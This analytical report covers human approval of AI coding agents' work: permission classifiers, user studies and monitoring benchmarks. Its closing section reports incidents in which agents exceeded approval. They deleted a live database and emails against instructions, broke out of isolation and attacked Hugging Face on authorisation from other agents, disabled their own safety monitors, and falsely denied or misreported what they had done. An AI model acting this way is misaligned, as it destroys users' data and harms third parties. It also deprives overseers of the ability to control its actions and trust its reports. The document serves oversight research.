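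### Careful with code, less careful with actions

An agent can do damage that never appears in the code it produces, for instance by reading a file of passwords or deleting data. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how they checked both the code and the agent's actions. About half (105) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, but 64 of them (61 percent) often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67 percent did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

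The 61 percent figure makes developers look more careless than they were, because it counts anyone who often approved even one of seven types of action without looking. It includes, for example, a developer who did this for web searches but checked every deletion. The figures for single types were lower, from 36 percent of all developers for using the internet or connected tools down to 21 percent for reading secrets and other sensitive files. Even 21 percent is a concern, because it is hard to think of a good reason to approve access to secrets without looking.

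Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy made up for it with other precautions. These developers tended to approve requests less carefully and used no more safeguards than anyone else. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. Developers of safety-critical systems were also laxer than others about six of the seven types of action.

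Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in each file, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands, without scrutiny. Only 20 percent of developers logged or audited their agents' actions, so most don't seem to check an agent's reports against a separate record. An inspector made that kind of check after a sergeant's letter exposed the false reports under General Lavelle, and confirmed that they were false by comparing them with a second record of the same raids.

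The survey relied on self-reports, and developers may be reluctant to admit carelessness. The researchers recruited volunteers, mainly through LinkedIn and a paid survey site, and discarded 380 of the 583 submissions as incomplete, duplicated, rushed or otherwise unusable. The percentages are therefore a rough guide to developers in general.

### Handing the approvals to software

In auto mode, a second AI model called a classifier replaces the human approver. The agent can read files and edit those in the user's project folder without its approval, because users can review and reverse such edits later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. A fast filter that errs towards blocking checks each one first. If the filter flags an action, the classifier reasons about it at greater length and makes the final decision.

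The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. Few human approvers have that protection, since they usually rely on the agent's own report at each gate. The classifier also treats anything the user did not ask for as unauthorised. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the classifier should block the cancellation, because the user never identified that job. The agent then has to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user for approval.

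In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work. It wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of them, while the fast filter alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5 percent. Anthropic also tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. It missed 17 percent of these, or about nine, while the filter alone would have missed 6.6 percent. The longer reasoning therefore prevents many needless interruptions but lets through more actions that overreach.

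The test has so few cases that the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. Anthropic took the cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore leaves out overreaching that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but interpreted an earlier consent too broadly. When one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history. It also tended to treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Sharon similarly stretched permission for a patrol, but he had been told the limit, while the classifier had to infer it. Sparse gating could make this problem worse, because approving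 a whole phase gives very broad consent. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Later tests produced very different miss rates, mainly because they used different kinds of danger.

| Test of the classifier | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Real overreaching by agents (52 cases) | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data (1,000 cases) | 5.7% |
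| Clearly dangerous commands from the tester study (1,053 cases) | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| Deliberately ambiguous requests (128 scenarios) | 81% |

The 81 percent figure comes from Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review*, which reports on an outside test of managing computer systems. Many of the risky changes in that test got past the classifier because the agent made them by editing project files, which the classifier doesn't check. Being able to reverse an edit is less reassuring when the file controls a live system. The scenarios were meant to be hard, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use, but a good human approver would also be most useful when requests are ambiguous.

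Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with testers, because users chose their own mode and Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work, where a mistake is likely to do more harm.

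In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who approved every action carefully. In August, it said auto mode was at least as safe as an average user. Both statements can be true if few users are careful, and the testers' results suggest that few are. Anthropic still advises people to review risky changes to live systems themselves.

### Plan approval in current tools

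Plan approval is still available, but users have to choose it. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes for Claude Code. In plan mode, the agent explores the project before changing it and can run commands that the classifier approves. Aleinikov (2026), in *Claude Code Modes Compared*, calls plan mode dead and says it now only blocks edits. That seems exaggerated, since the gate is meant to block edits until the user has seen a plan. A user can start in plan mode and then switch to auto mode for the work, which amounts to sparse gating with automatic checks on actions between gates.

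OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar automatic check called Auto-review. According to Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, a separate reviewer agent makes the final decision on actions at the edge of the coding agent's permissions. In both products, people can still approve the direction of the work while software approves the steps.

Users seem to take plans more seriously than single actions. They reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3 percent of permission requests. Anthropic takes this as evidence of closer scrutiny. It may be, but a plan also contains more to disagree with. If a plan bundled sixteen separate choices and users objected to each one 3 percent of the time, they would reject 39 percent of plans without reading any more closely. Many rejections are probably requests for another draft. The rejection rate does show that people aren't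 approving plans by reflex, but not whether they notice a plan's flaws, which experiments have begun to test.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, in July and August 2025. Many put real effort into planning, some of which resembled a backbrief. They asked the agent to explain its proposed approach, broke large jobs into small ones that they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the most important piece of code themselves to show what they meant.

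When the developers then reviewed the finished work, they tended to assume that if the plan looked good, the agent had followed it and the result was good too. The final review is therefore a less independent check than it appears. The retailer's head of operations, for example, could have approved an excellent migration plan and later read the agent's report as confirmation that the agent had followed it.

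### Whether experienced users still watch

Experienced users interrupt the agent more often, which is the best evidence that they remain active. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57 percent of developers also said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary. Users who have turned off hundreds of routine approval requests may have more attention left to notice when the agent is taking the wrong approach.

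In interviews, Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers rarely monitored agents in real time, and that those who did mostly skimmed. Some noticed trouble only because a job was taking unusually long. The developers had split their work into small tasks that finished quickly, so they may have had little reason to watch. This explanation will become weaker as agents work for longer.

Both accounts could be accurate, because people can watch the direction of the work without checking each action. Experienced users have probably stopped checking most actions while still supervising the work. The developers in the survey most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65 percent), chosen a poor or overcomplicated approach (54 percent) or changed more than they had asked (51 percent). Only 34 percent had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive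 command.

That kind of attention suits phase gates fairly well, since plans are mostly about direction. It is much less likely to catch a small mid-phase decision that looks like normal progress. When the retailer's agent merged the twins, it was doing its assigned task by an approach the head of operations had approved, and nothing about its pace or direction would have prompted her to check.

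## Two experiments on people who approve plans and finished work

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans they see, but that figure does not show whether they reject the right ones. Testing this requires plans and finished work whose faults the researchers already know. Two experiments used such material, one with plans for everyday errands and one with short pieces of code. In both, people trusted or accepted most of the faulty work.

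### Trust in good and bad plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people who each did six online errands with an AI assistant: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The errands were simulated, so no real money moved. The assistant wrote a step-by-step plan and then turned each main step into one action.

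The researchers divided the participants into four groups of about sixty. One group could edit the plan before the assistant carried it out, much as at a plan gate. A second group could not edit the plan but could approve, correct or replace each action before it happened, which is per-action approval. A third group could do both, and a fourth could do neither. Participants in all four groups said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result.

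Three of the original plans had faults and three did not. He and colleagues counted a person's trust as "calibrated" if they trusted a flawless plan or distrusted a faulty one. Only 3 to 27 percent of each group had calibrated trust on the errands with faulty plans, compared with 75 to 97 percent on the other errands.

Both results mostly show that people tend to say yes, even though the second looks much better than the first. The 127 people who could not edit plans all judged the same ones. About 87 percent of them trusted the faulty plans and about 87 percent trusted the good ones, so their answers did not distinguish between the two. The faulty plans were also for errands that a pilot group had rated as riskier, which should have made people more suspicious of them.

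The scoring was too harsh in one case. The credit-card plan left out a step for looking up the full card number, yet it led to a correct result 78 percent of the time when the assistant ran on its own. People who expected it to work were mostly right, but the study counted them as wrong. The currency plan was bound to fail because it put two transactions into one step, so the assistant bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Most people reading that plan as ordinary English would see nothing wrong with it, although the study's tutorial explained the rule it broke.

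Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. On average, the edits made the plans slightly worse, lowering their score from 3.8 to 3.6 or 3.7 on a five-point scale. They improved the currency plan but damaged all three good plans, especially the alarm plan. Among people who had no say in the later actions, editing the alarm plan cut the share of correct results from 95 to 75 percent.

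People who change many plans are therefore not necessarily catching faults. Developers who reject a coding agent's plan probably do better than these participants, because they know their own projects and can ask for a new draft instead of rewriting the steps.

### A flawless plan and the wrong trip

The trip to Japan shows most clearly what a plan gate cannot do. The traveller wanted to visit seven places in a week, one of them on a fixed date, and to pay no more than 10,000 yen a night for hotels. The assistant planned to draw up some itineraries, ask the user to choose one, and then book the hotels. The researchers gave this plan 5 out of 5.

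The assistant then usually chose the first itinerary itself, although only the second matched the request. It went on to book hotels for the wrong route.

The currency errand went wrong in the opposite way. This is how often each group ended up with a correct result:

| What people could do | Currency exchange | Trip to Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 6% |
| Edit the plan | 10% | 3% |
| Approve each action | 0% | 23% |
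| Both | 13% | 22% |

The plan for the currency errand left out a sale. Approving each action did not help, because the missing sale never came up for approval. In the trip, the error was a single value, "route-1" instead of "route-2", and it arose after the plan was complete, so editing the plan could not fix it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, says that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single action. Shattuck's battalion commanders ran into a similar limit. They heard their captains' plans in person, then rejected nearly half of what the captains did once events changed.

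The travel plan included an approval gate, since it told the assistant to ask the user which route to take. This would have reassured a careful reader, but the assistant could take only one action per step, and it used that action to choose the route itself. If an agent's plan includes checking with the user before an action, the approver needs to know whether anything enforces that check.

Per-action approval also worked badly. It gave people a chance to catch the wrong route, but more than three-quarters still ended up with a wrong result. To catch the error, they had to compare the proposed route with a long request, and many apparently did not.

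Across all six errands, the assistant got 54 percent of results right on its own and 56 percent when people took part in both stages, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The people who took part reported more mental effort and less confidence.

The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. It failed in about a third of the cases where the plan was flawless, and in nearly half of those failures it could not produce a valid action. Current agents seldom fail in such basic ways, so the success rates are out of date. The limit on plan approval still applies, because people who approve only the plan cannot catch choices the agent makes afterward. The problem with trust may have grown, since newer models write more convincing plans and give people fewer reasons to doubt them.

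### Code that passed its checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people approve finished work in *Looks Fine to Me*. Their 36 participants all knew at least basic Python, and each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote one function at a time, automatic checks ran on each one, and the participant decided when it was ready to hand over.

The researchers controlled which faults the agent's code had. The code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the checks fail in two others, and had a silent fault, which the checks missed, in the remaining two. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

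People found and fixed 28 of 71 silent faults (39 percent). In 34 of the 43 misses (79 percent), they had rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. One attempt had no usable result.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra five minutes went to more careful checking and some to fixing the fault.

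The tasks varied widely in difficulty. Nine of twelve people fixed a billing program that ignored refunds. Only one of twelve fixed a timetable program that was supposed to merge overlapping classes in the same room but also merged classes that ran back to back. The retailer's agent made the same kind of mistake with the twins, using a merging rule that was slightly too broad. In both cases, the agent could truthfully report that no overlaps or duplicates remained.

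Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no visible difference. So a company choosing someone to approve an agent's database work should probably value knowledge of databases over knowledge of agents.

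### Where the checking broke down

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory automatic checks. But in 23 of those cases, the checking was generic, such as rerunning the example they had been given or telling the agent to check its own code.

In 40 cases, people examined something specific to the task's requirements, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that exposed the fault. Of those 35 people, five did not understand the evidence, four understood it but failed to fix the code, and 26 fixed the code. Two more faults came to light in other ways.

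People who had produced evidence of the fault fixed it about three-quarters of the time, while those who had not almost never did. This suggests that asking an approver for one test that would fail if the work were wrong is more useful than telling them to review the work carefully. For the billing program, a good test is a charge followed by an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. The hard part is thinking of the test. Entering two siblings with the same birthday would have exposed the retailer's merge rule in a minute, but only if someone had thought to try it.

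Halfway through the session, participants saw the results of their first three solutions. They fixed 28 percent of the silent faults in the first half and 51 percent in the second. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but several participants said that seeing the results had made them check more carefully. Participants' confidence hardly changed, and it was still high when they missed a fault.

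A principal could copy this feedback. If a clerk checks fifty of the retailer's merged records after each phase, the head of operations should see what the clerk found and compare it with what she approved, because approvers have little chance to learn from mistakes they never hear about.

People's ratings of their own thoroughness were a better guide to whether they had fixed a fault than their confidence was. Sixteen participants fixed one silent fault and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. An approval form should therefore ask what the approver checked instead of how sure they are. Counting clicks and keystrokes would be less useful, because participants who fixed a fault spent more of their time not typing, probably because they were reading and thinking.

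### Whether a visible failure keeps people alert

Dissanayake and colleagues looked at whether people kept distrusting the agent after a failed check gave them an obvious reason to. When a silent fault came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11.

The second figure, 9 percent, comes from just six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. It is also far below the roughly 39 percent that participants managed before they had seen any visible failure. If the warning had simply worn off, they should have fallen back to about that level, so chance probably explains part of the drop. If the effect is real, a single success is enough to undo the lesson of a failure, which would be alarming for anyone who approves an agent's work.

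### What older research adds

Psychologists studied this problem in pilots and plant operators before AI agents existed. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire on the subject, defines complacency as checking an automated system less often than its supervisor should and missing failures as a result. Both experts and novices do this, and reliable systems make it more likely. In an earlier experiment the paper describes, people caught more failures when the system failed more often, but they still did worse than people who did the task by hand.

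Approval fatigue comes from answering too many requests, so having fewer gates should reduce it. But sparse gating does not address complacency, which comes from a run of good results and can develop after only a handful of gates.

One clear advantage of sparse gating over continuous watching is that approvers need to concentrate only during each review. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, several studies found that people cannot sustain efficient attention for hours and get worse at noticing rare signals the longer they watch.

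But the approver also knows little about what happened in the meantime. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026) describes how people who only supervise an automated system become less able to predict what it will do, and may struggle to find the cause when it fails. Reading a report three times is unlikely to give the retailer's head of operations the understanding she would have gained by doing the migration herself.

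### What neither experiment tested

The tasks in both experiments took minutes, but sparse gating is meant for work that takes hours. No participant had to judge a thousand actions from a one-page report. The programmers could read every line of a single function, so they were much better placed to judge the work than most people at a phase gate.

Faults were also unusually common. Two-thirds of the programming tasks began with faulty code, and half of that code visibly failed its checks. The research on complacency suggests that people would check an agent's work less carefully if it were almost always right. In that respect, 39 percent may be optimistic for ordinary work.

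Other differences suggest that real approvers might catch more faults. Neither study used professional approvers, and the seven advanced programmers did better than average. Participants also had little at stake. He and colleagues paid a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result, and one of the programmers said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve more effort. An engineer who will have to repair a ruined database has a stronger reason to look. We therefore can't tell from these experiments what share of faults a real approver would catch, but they show that approval and confidence are poor substitutes for measuring it.

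### Better displays, or more involvement

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies on presenting an agent's work so that people miss fewer errors. In each study, twelve people reviewed the work of an agent that browses the web. In the first, people found the agent's record long and tedious and overlooked small mistakes. One participant ordered a pizza and two side dishes and believed the agent's log, which listed three items, but the shopping cart contained only two.

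The researchers then tried three kinds of summary. A flowchart of the agent's steps led people to the fewest errors. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable, which is worrying for gate reports because many of them describe that process.

The final design instead listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With only twelve people, the study could have been too small to detect a moderate gain in accuracy. Still, a clearer report may make approvers feel better informed without making them much better at judging the agent's work.

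Another remedy is to involve people while the work is happening. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) presents PISTA, a spreadsheet agent that splits its work into separate actions and lets the user step in at each one. Its users found errors that, according to the researchers, a review at the end would have missed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also argue that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors and that people need to supervise the work as it runs. This is good advice for a spreadsheet that takes an afternoon, but in a job with four thousand actions it brings back the labour that sparse gating was supposed to save.

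### Whether software can pick out what matters

A second AI model could read the agent's work and point the approver to the few decisions that deserve attention. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, which measures how well models do this. It has three tests, each with 100 cases from software projects.

In the first test, SpecGAP, the researchers deleted about five requirements from a project's written specification and left the code alone. The monitor model has to notice code behavior that the specification no longer covers. The retailer's merge rule would be an example of this kind of gap, since nobody had told the agent what counted as a duplicate. In SilentSwap, the specification is unchanged, but the code contains five small changes that contradict it and still pass the project's existing tests.

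The third test, FeedbackTrace, is the closest to an approval gate. It uses real sessions in which a user eventually objected to a coding agent's decision. The monitor receives only the part of the session before the objection and must identify the decision, explain why it matters and specify what the user should confirm.

The raw record of a long session is as awkward for a model as for a person, so Sun and colleagues also propose a way to organise it, which they call an evidence-grounded behavior graph. In a session like those in FeedbackTrace, it works as follows:

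1. A program cuts the record into small pieces of evidence, such as one paragraph of the agent's reply or one command with its result, and keeps track of where each came from.
2. It groups the pieces into behaviours. Each behaviour puts together what the user asked for, what the agent did about it and what the agent said in response.
3. It groups the behaviours by task and links tasks that follow or refer to each other.
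4. The monitor reads the organised record and picks out the decision that most needs the user's attention, citing one or two pieces of evidence.

The first three steps follow fixed rules and use no AI model, so they cannot produce made-up evidence. An approver could use the same arrangement because it puts the agent's claims next to the commands and results that should support them, whereas the participant with the missing side dish had only the agent's claim.

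On the real sessions, the best score for naming the decision was 0.518 out of 1, from the Chinese model GLM-5.3 using the graph. Two other AI models judged each answer, giving 1 for a full match, 0.5 for capturing part of the right decision, and 0 otherwise. The score is the average of these marks, so it doesn't mean that GLM-5.3 named the decision correctly in 52 percent of sessions. Based on the researchers' separate count of failures, it appears to have received full marks in 45 of the 100 sessions from one judge and 34 from the other, with partial credit in about 25 more.

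The graph improved this score for seven of the eight models but hardly raised the best score, because GPT-5.6 Terra had already reached 0.513 without it. It helped more with long sessions. Three models working from the raw record found at least one correct piece of evidence in 67 percent of the shortest third of sessions, but in only 42 percent of the longest third. The graph raised the figure for the longest third by about 11 percentage points. This gain is useful because approvers most need help with long sessions, but the monitors still cited no correct evidence in nearly half of them.

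Sun and colleagues examined the failures of three models that used the graph on the real sessions. In every case the model had the evidence it needed, so missing information was not the main problem. The models had reasoning switched off or set to low, and they could probably do better with more reasoning.

In the main test, every session contained a decision worth raising, and the models were told this in their instructions. To measure false alarms, the researchers ran another trial in which half the sessions contained no such decision. With the graph, GLM-5.3 raised an alarm in 54 percent of the sessions with such a decision and 16 percent of those without. GPT-5.6 Luna raised one in 94 percent and 84 percent respectively, so its alarms are almost useless for telling the two kinds of session apart.

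Suppose one session in ten contains a decision that a person should see. At GLM-5.3's rates, the monitor would flag about 20 of every 100 sessions. About five of those flags would be correct, and the monitor would miss almost as many sessions that it should have flagged. Reading 20 reports to find five problems is a reasonable use of an approver's time, but the absence of a flag would be weak evidence that a phase had gone well.

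Sun and colleagues also built the graph into review tools for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and tried them on five research tasks. In one, the plan asked for the best settings for a classifier but did not say whether accuracy or recall (the share of true cases the classifier finds) mattered more. Without the tools, Codex chose accuracy itself and explained the choice afterwards, although recall had dropped from 100 to 33 percent. With the tools, it asked the user first. In another task, Codex reported a successful test of a live connection when it had only reused a stored response, and the review led it to correct the claim.

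These examples are encouraging, but the researchers ran each task only once with the tools and once without, and they based the tasks on failures they already knew about. Codex was also reviewing its own work. The tools made it look at the evidence, but an approver would still rely on the agent's judgement about what the evidence meant.

The real sessions are also limited as a test of oversight because they contain only decisions that a user noticed and disliked, such as deleting a file. If the retailer's agent merges a customer's account with a twin's, the customer is not in the session to object, so a monitor could do very well on this test and still never learn to flag that kind of decision.

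## Agents that exceeded what people had approved, 2025–2026

In four incidents between July 2025 and October 2026, agents working for people who meant no harm did things nobody had approved, usually before anyone could object. One agent deleted a company's database, and another deleted a researcher's email. About 700 agents run by OpenAI joined a break-in at another company, and two others weakened the monitoring that OpenAI used to catch misbehaviour.

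The people involved relied on two kinds of gate. At an enforced gate, software stops the agent until a human approves. At an instructed gate, someone has told the agent to wait, but it still has all the access it needs to continue. The two look the same as long as the agent waits for approval, so a principal may not find out which kind they have until the agent continues without it.

### A freeze that depended on the agent

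In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had worked with the agent for nine days, according to a press article quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. He then declared a "code and action freeze", which Fortune (2025) describes as a measure to prevent any changes to live systems. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Dhaka Stream.

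The freeze seems to have been only an instruction, since the agent could still run commands on the live database. Lemkin had some warning that the agent might ignore it. In a post reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, he wrote that he had been eager to get back to work that day even though the agent was "constantly ignoring code freezes".

He found the damage himself. When he questioned the agent, it acknowledged running commands without permission. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent said it had "panicked", but this is weak evidence about the cause because a model can generate false explanations for its actions. Replit recovered the data.

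Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said that such a deletion "should never be possible". The company's fixes included separating databases, presumably so that an agent working on a test version cannot reach the live one. If so, Replit replaced an instruction with an enforced limit that works whether or not the agent obeys a freeze.

### An instruction lost in a long session

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, used an agent called OpenClaw to help with her email. In February 2026 she told it to suggest messages to archive or delete, but added, "don't action until I tell you to". TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent had handled a small test inbox well for weeks. After she connected it to her real inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails.

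Yue noticed while it was happening and sent several commands to stop, which had no effect. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and, according to HackerNoon, shut down its processes. This worked because, unlike her earlier orders to wait and to stop, it didn't depend on the agent acting on a message.

Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains the likely cause. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the software compresses the earlier text, a process called context compaction. Yue's larger inbox triggered compaction, and the compressed version left out her instruction to wait. She had already deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but she was not sure she had found them all.

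It is unclear whether she permanently lost any messages. HackerNoon says the agent "bulk-trashed" them, and people can usually recover email from the trash. The title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent "tried" to delete them.

The weeks of testing did not reveal the problem because the test inbox was small. People who test an agent on short jobs learn little about whether it will remember the rules on a long one. Agents other than OpenClaw have the problem too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that took unwanted actions during internal use, so the company paused access to it. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, though extra training helped.

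Instructed gates are therefore poorly suited to sparse gating. OpenAI also added a monitor that does not depend on the agent remembering the user's limits. It reviews the whole session, and can pause it and alert the user if the agent seems to be getting around one of them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to exploit one specified weakness in a practice program, so attacking a real company was far outside the task. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but it meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another.

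The agents got past that isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board inside one of OpenAI's internal services. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Around 95 percent of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

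Most of these agents had been stuck. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Many agents got the answers by cheating, but assumed that an automatic scorer would check how they got them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

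People at OpenAI had seen several warning signs, but they did not know about the break-in while it was under way. This is what they knew and did:

| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Responders trace a security alert to ExploitGym agents, and on-call staff advise that stopping the test is not required |
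| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders find that an intruder has had administrator-level control of the internal service, and rebuild it |
| 7 July | OpenAI allows the tests to resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, unnoticed by OpenAI |
| 17 July | After Hugging Face announces a break-in, OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads to an investigation |
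| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |

OpenAI thus learned of its role nine days after the break-in began. Hugging Face, the third party, had already cut off the agents' access on 13 July. A large share of the agents had all stopped running at once on 12 July, but METR could not find out why.

Some of the damage was permanent, because agents had downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data into a public dataset. OpenAI could still remove the administrator accounts its agents had created, and Hugging Face could cancel stolen credentials.

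Most of this timeline comes from OpenAI. METR's investigators, who included a researcher from Redwood Research, spent six days at the company. They used AI for most of the analysis of the agents' records and checked a small number of excerpts themselves. OpenAI chose the dates the review covered, could remove confidential material, and excluded its own safeguards and response. Fortune (2026) also pointed out the narrow range of dates.

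### The restart on 7 July

METR writes that OpenAI "gave approval to restart experiments" on 7 July. This approval is the closest thing to a phase gate in the incident, because it came after the tests had stopped and people had investigated. Neither METR nor OpenAI says who gave it, what that person saw, or whether anyone had to approve the work again once it was running.

The security team had fixed the weakness it knew about, and the rebuild had also wiped the message board. But according to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders handling the incident did not know about the board or understand its significance. Others in the company knew something about it, just as people below the top level had known about Challenger's seals.

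The repair addressed the route the agents had used but not their tendency to look for such routes, and many of them were about to receive the same impossible tasks. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about three hours after the earliest runs METR examined had started. It would have been useful to ask at the restart what the agents were likely to try next.

The decision on 27 June may have been a worse mistake, because responders had already connected the alert to ExploitGym and a message board. They had the information that the leaders lacked in July, but the test continued.

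### Approval from other agents

The agents set up gates among themselves, posting HOLD to make others wait, VETO to block a plan and GO to approve one. Some of these gates worked. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the group for consent. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent dropped it.

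Other gates let agents proceed without a person's approval. One agent announced a risky plan and said it would go ahead unless somebody objected within about forty seconds. Another hesitated because its task did not cover attacking a real company, but carried on after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation.

No human had given either agent authority to approve anything. OpenAI thinks its agents were too willing to adopt one another's goals, and now plans to train its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. A record of approval is of little use unless it shows who approved and whether they had the authority to do so. Approvals by agents can also mislead reviewers. METR used an AI model to examine a malicious change that one agent had proposed to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. When the investigators asked it to look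 again, the model suggested that the first review might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

Some agents refused to take part in the attack, but METR found only three to six records in which an agent considered alerting a human or reporting the activity outside the group, and no agent did either. Any agents that raised concerns raised them with the group carrying out the attack, whereas Sergeant Franks told a senator about the false raid reports after his superiors overruled him.

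### Routine instructions and the safety monitors

The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two more incidents, which OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. Both happened during ordinary coding work inside the company. On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. It had been instructed not to send messages on the workplace chat app. Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its monitor while copying code from another project, then told the human programmer that it had not.

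The people had approved a repair and some copying, and neither job required weaker monitoring. Since the Astra agent denied the change, OpenAI probably found out from the code or the logs. OpenAI could turn the monitoring back on, but it could not monitor the work that agents had already done without it.

OpenAI said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. According to The Korea Times, the company had not determined whether the agents had been overzealous in following instructions, a fairly innocent form of over-persistence, or had a tendency to evade monitoring. Journalists have stressed different aspects. TechSpot wrote in the headline of *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* that the agents "lied about it". Rao (2026), in *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*, sees evidence that the safeguards built to control AI are vulnerable to it. Zorz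 (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, treats the reason as unknown.

OpenAI's milder explanation fits the Sol agent fairly well. If the alerts went out through the chat app, switching them off was a literal way to obey the instruction about messages. Claude Code's automatic approver makes similar mistakes about consent, and Sharon did much the same when he had permission for a patrol but fought a battle. The explanation fits the Astra agent less well, because copying code is no obvious reason to remove a monitor, though an agent might drop any component the new project didn't seem to need.

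OpenAI had also seen several other agents start software with monitoring switched off. To help tell whether agents do this to evade monitoring, it could check how often they leave out other components that are equally unnecessary for their tasks. If they leave out monitoring much more often, evasion becomes the better explanation.

Rao's point holds whichever explanation is right. The agents could change the monitoring meant to catch them, so it did not fully count as an enforced control.

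### False accounts to the people in charge

Replit's agent told Lemkin that nobody could reverse the deletion. Masad said afterwards that a user could restore a whole project with one click, and The Stack notes that Replit's documentation explained how. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent at first. If he had started rebuilding the database by hand because of this false claim, he would have wasted days of work.

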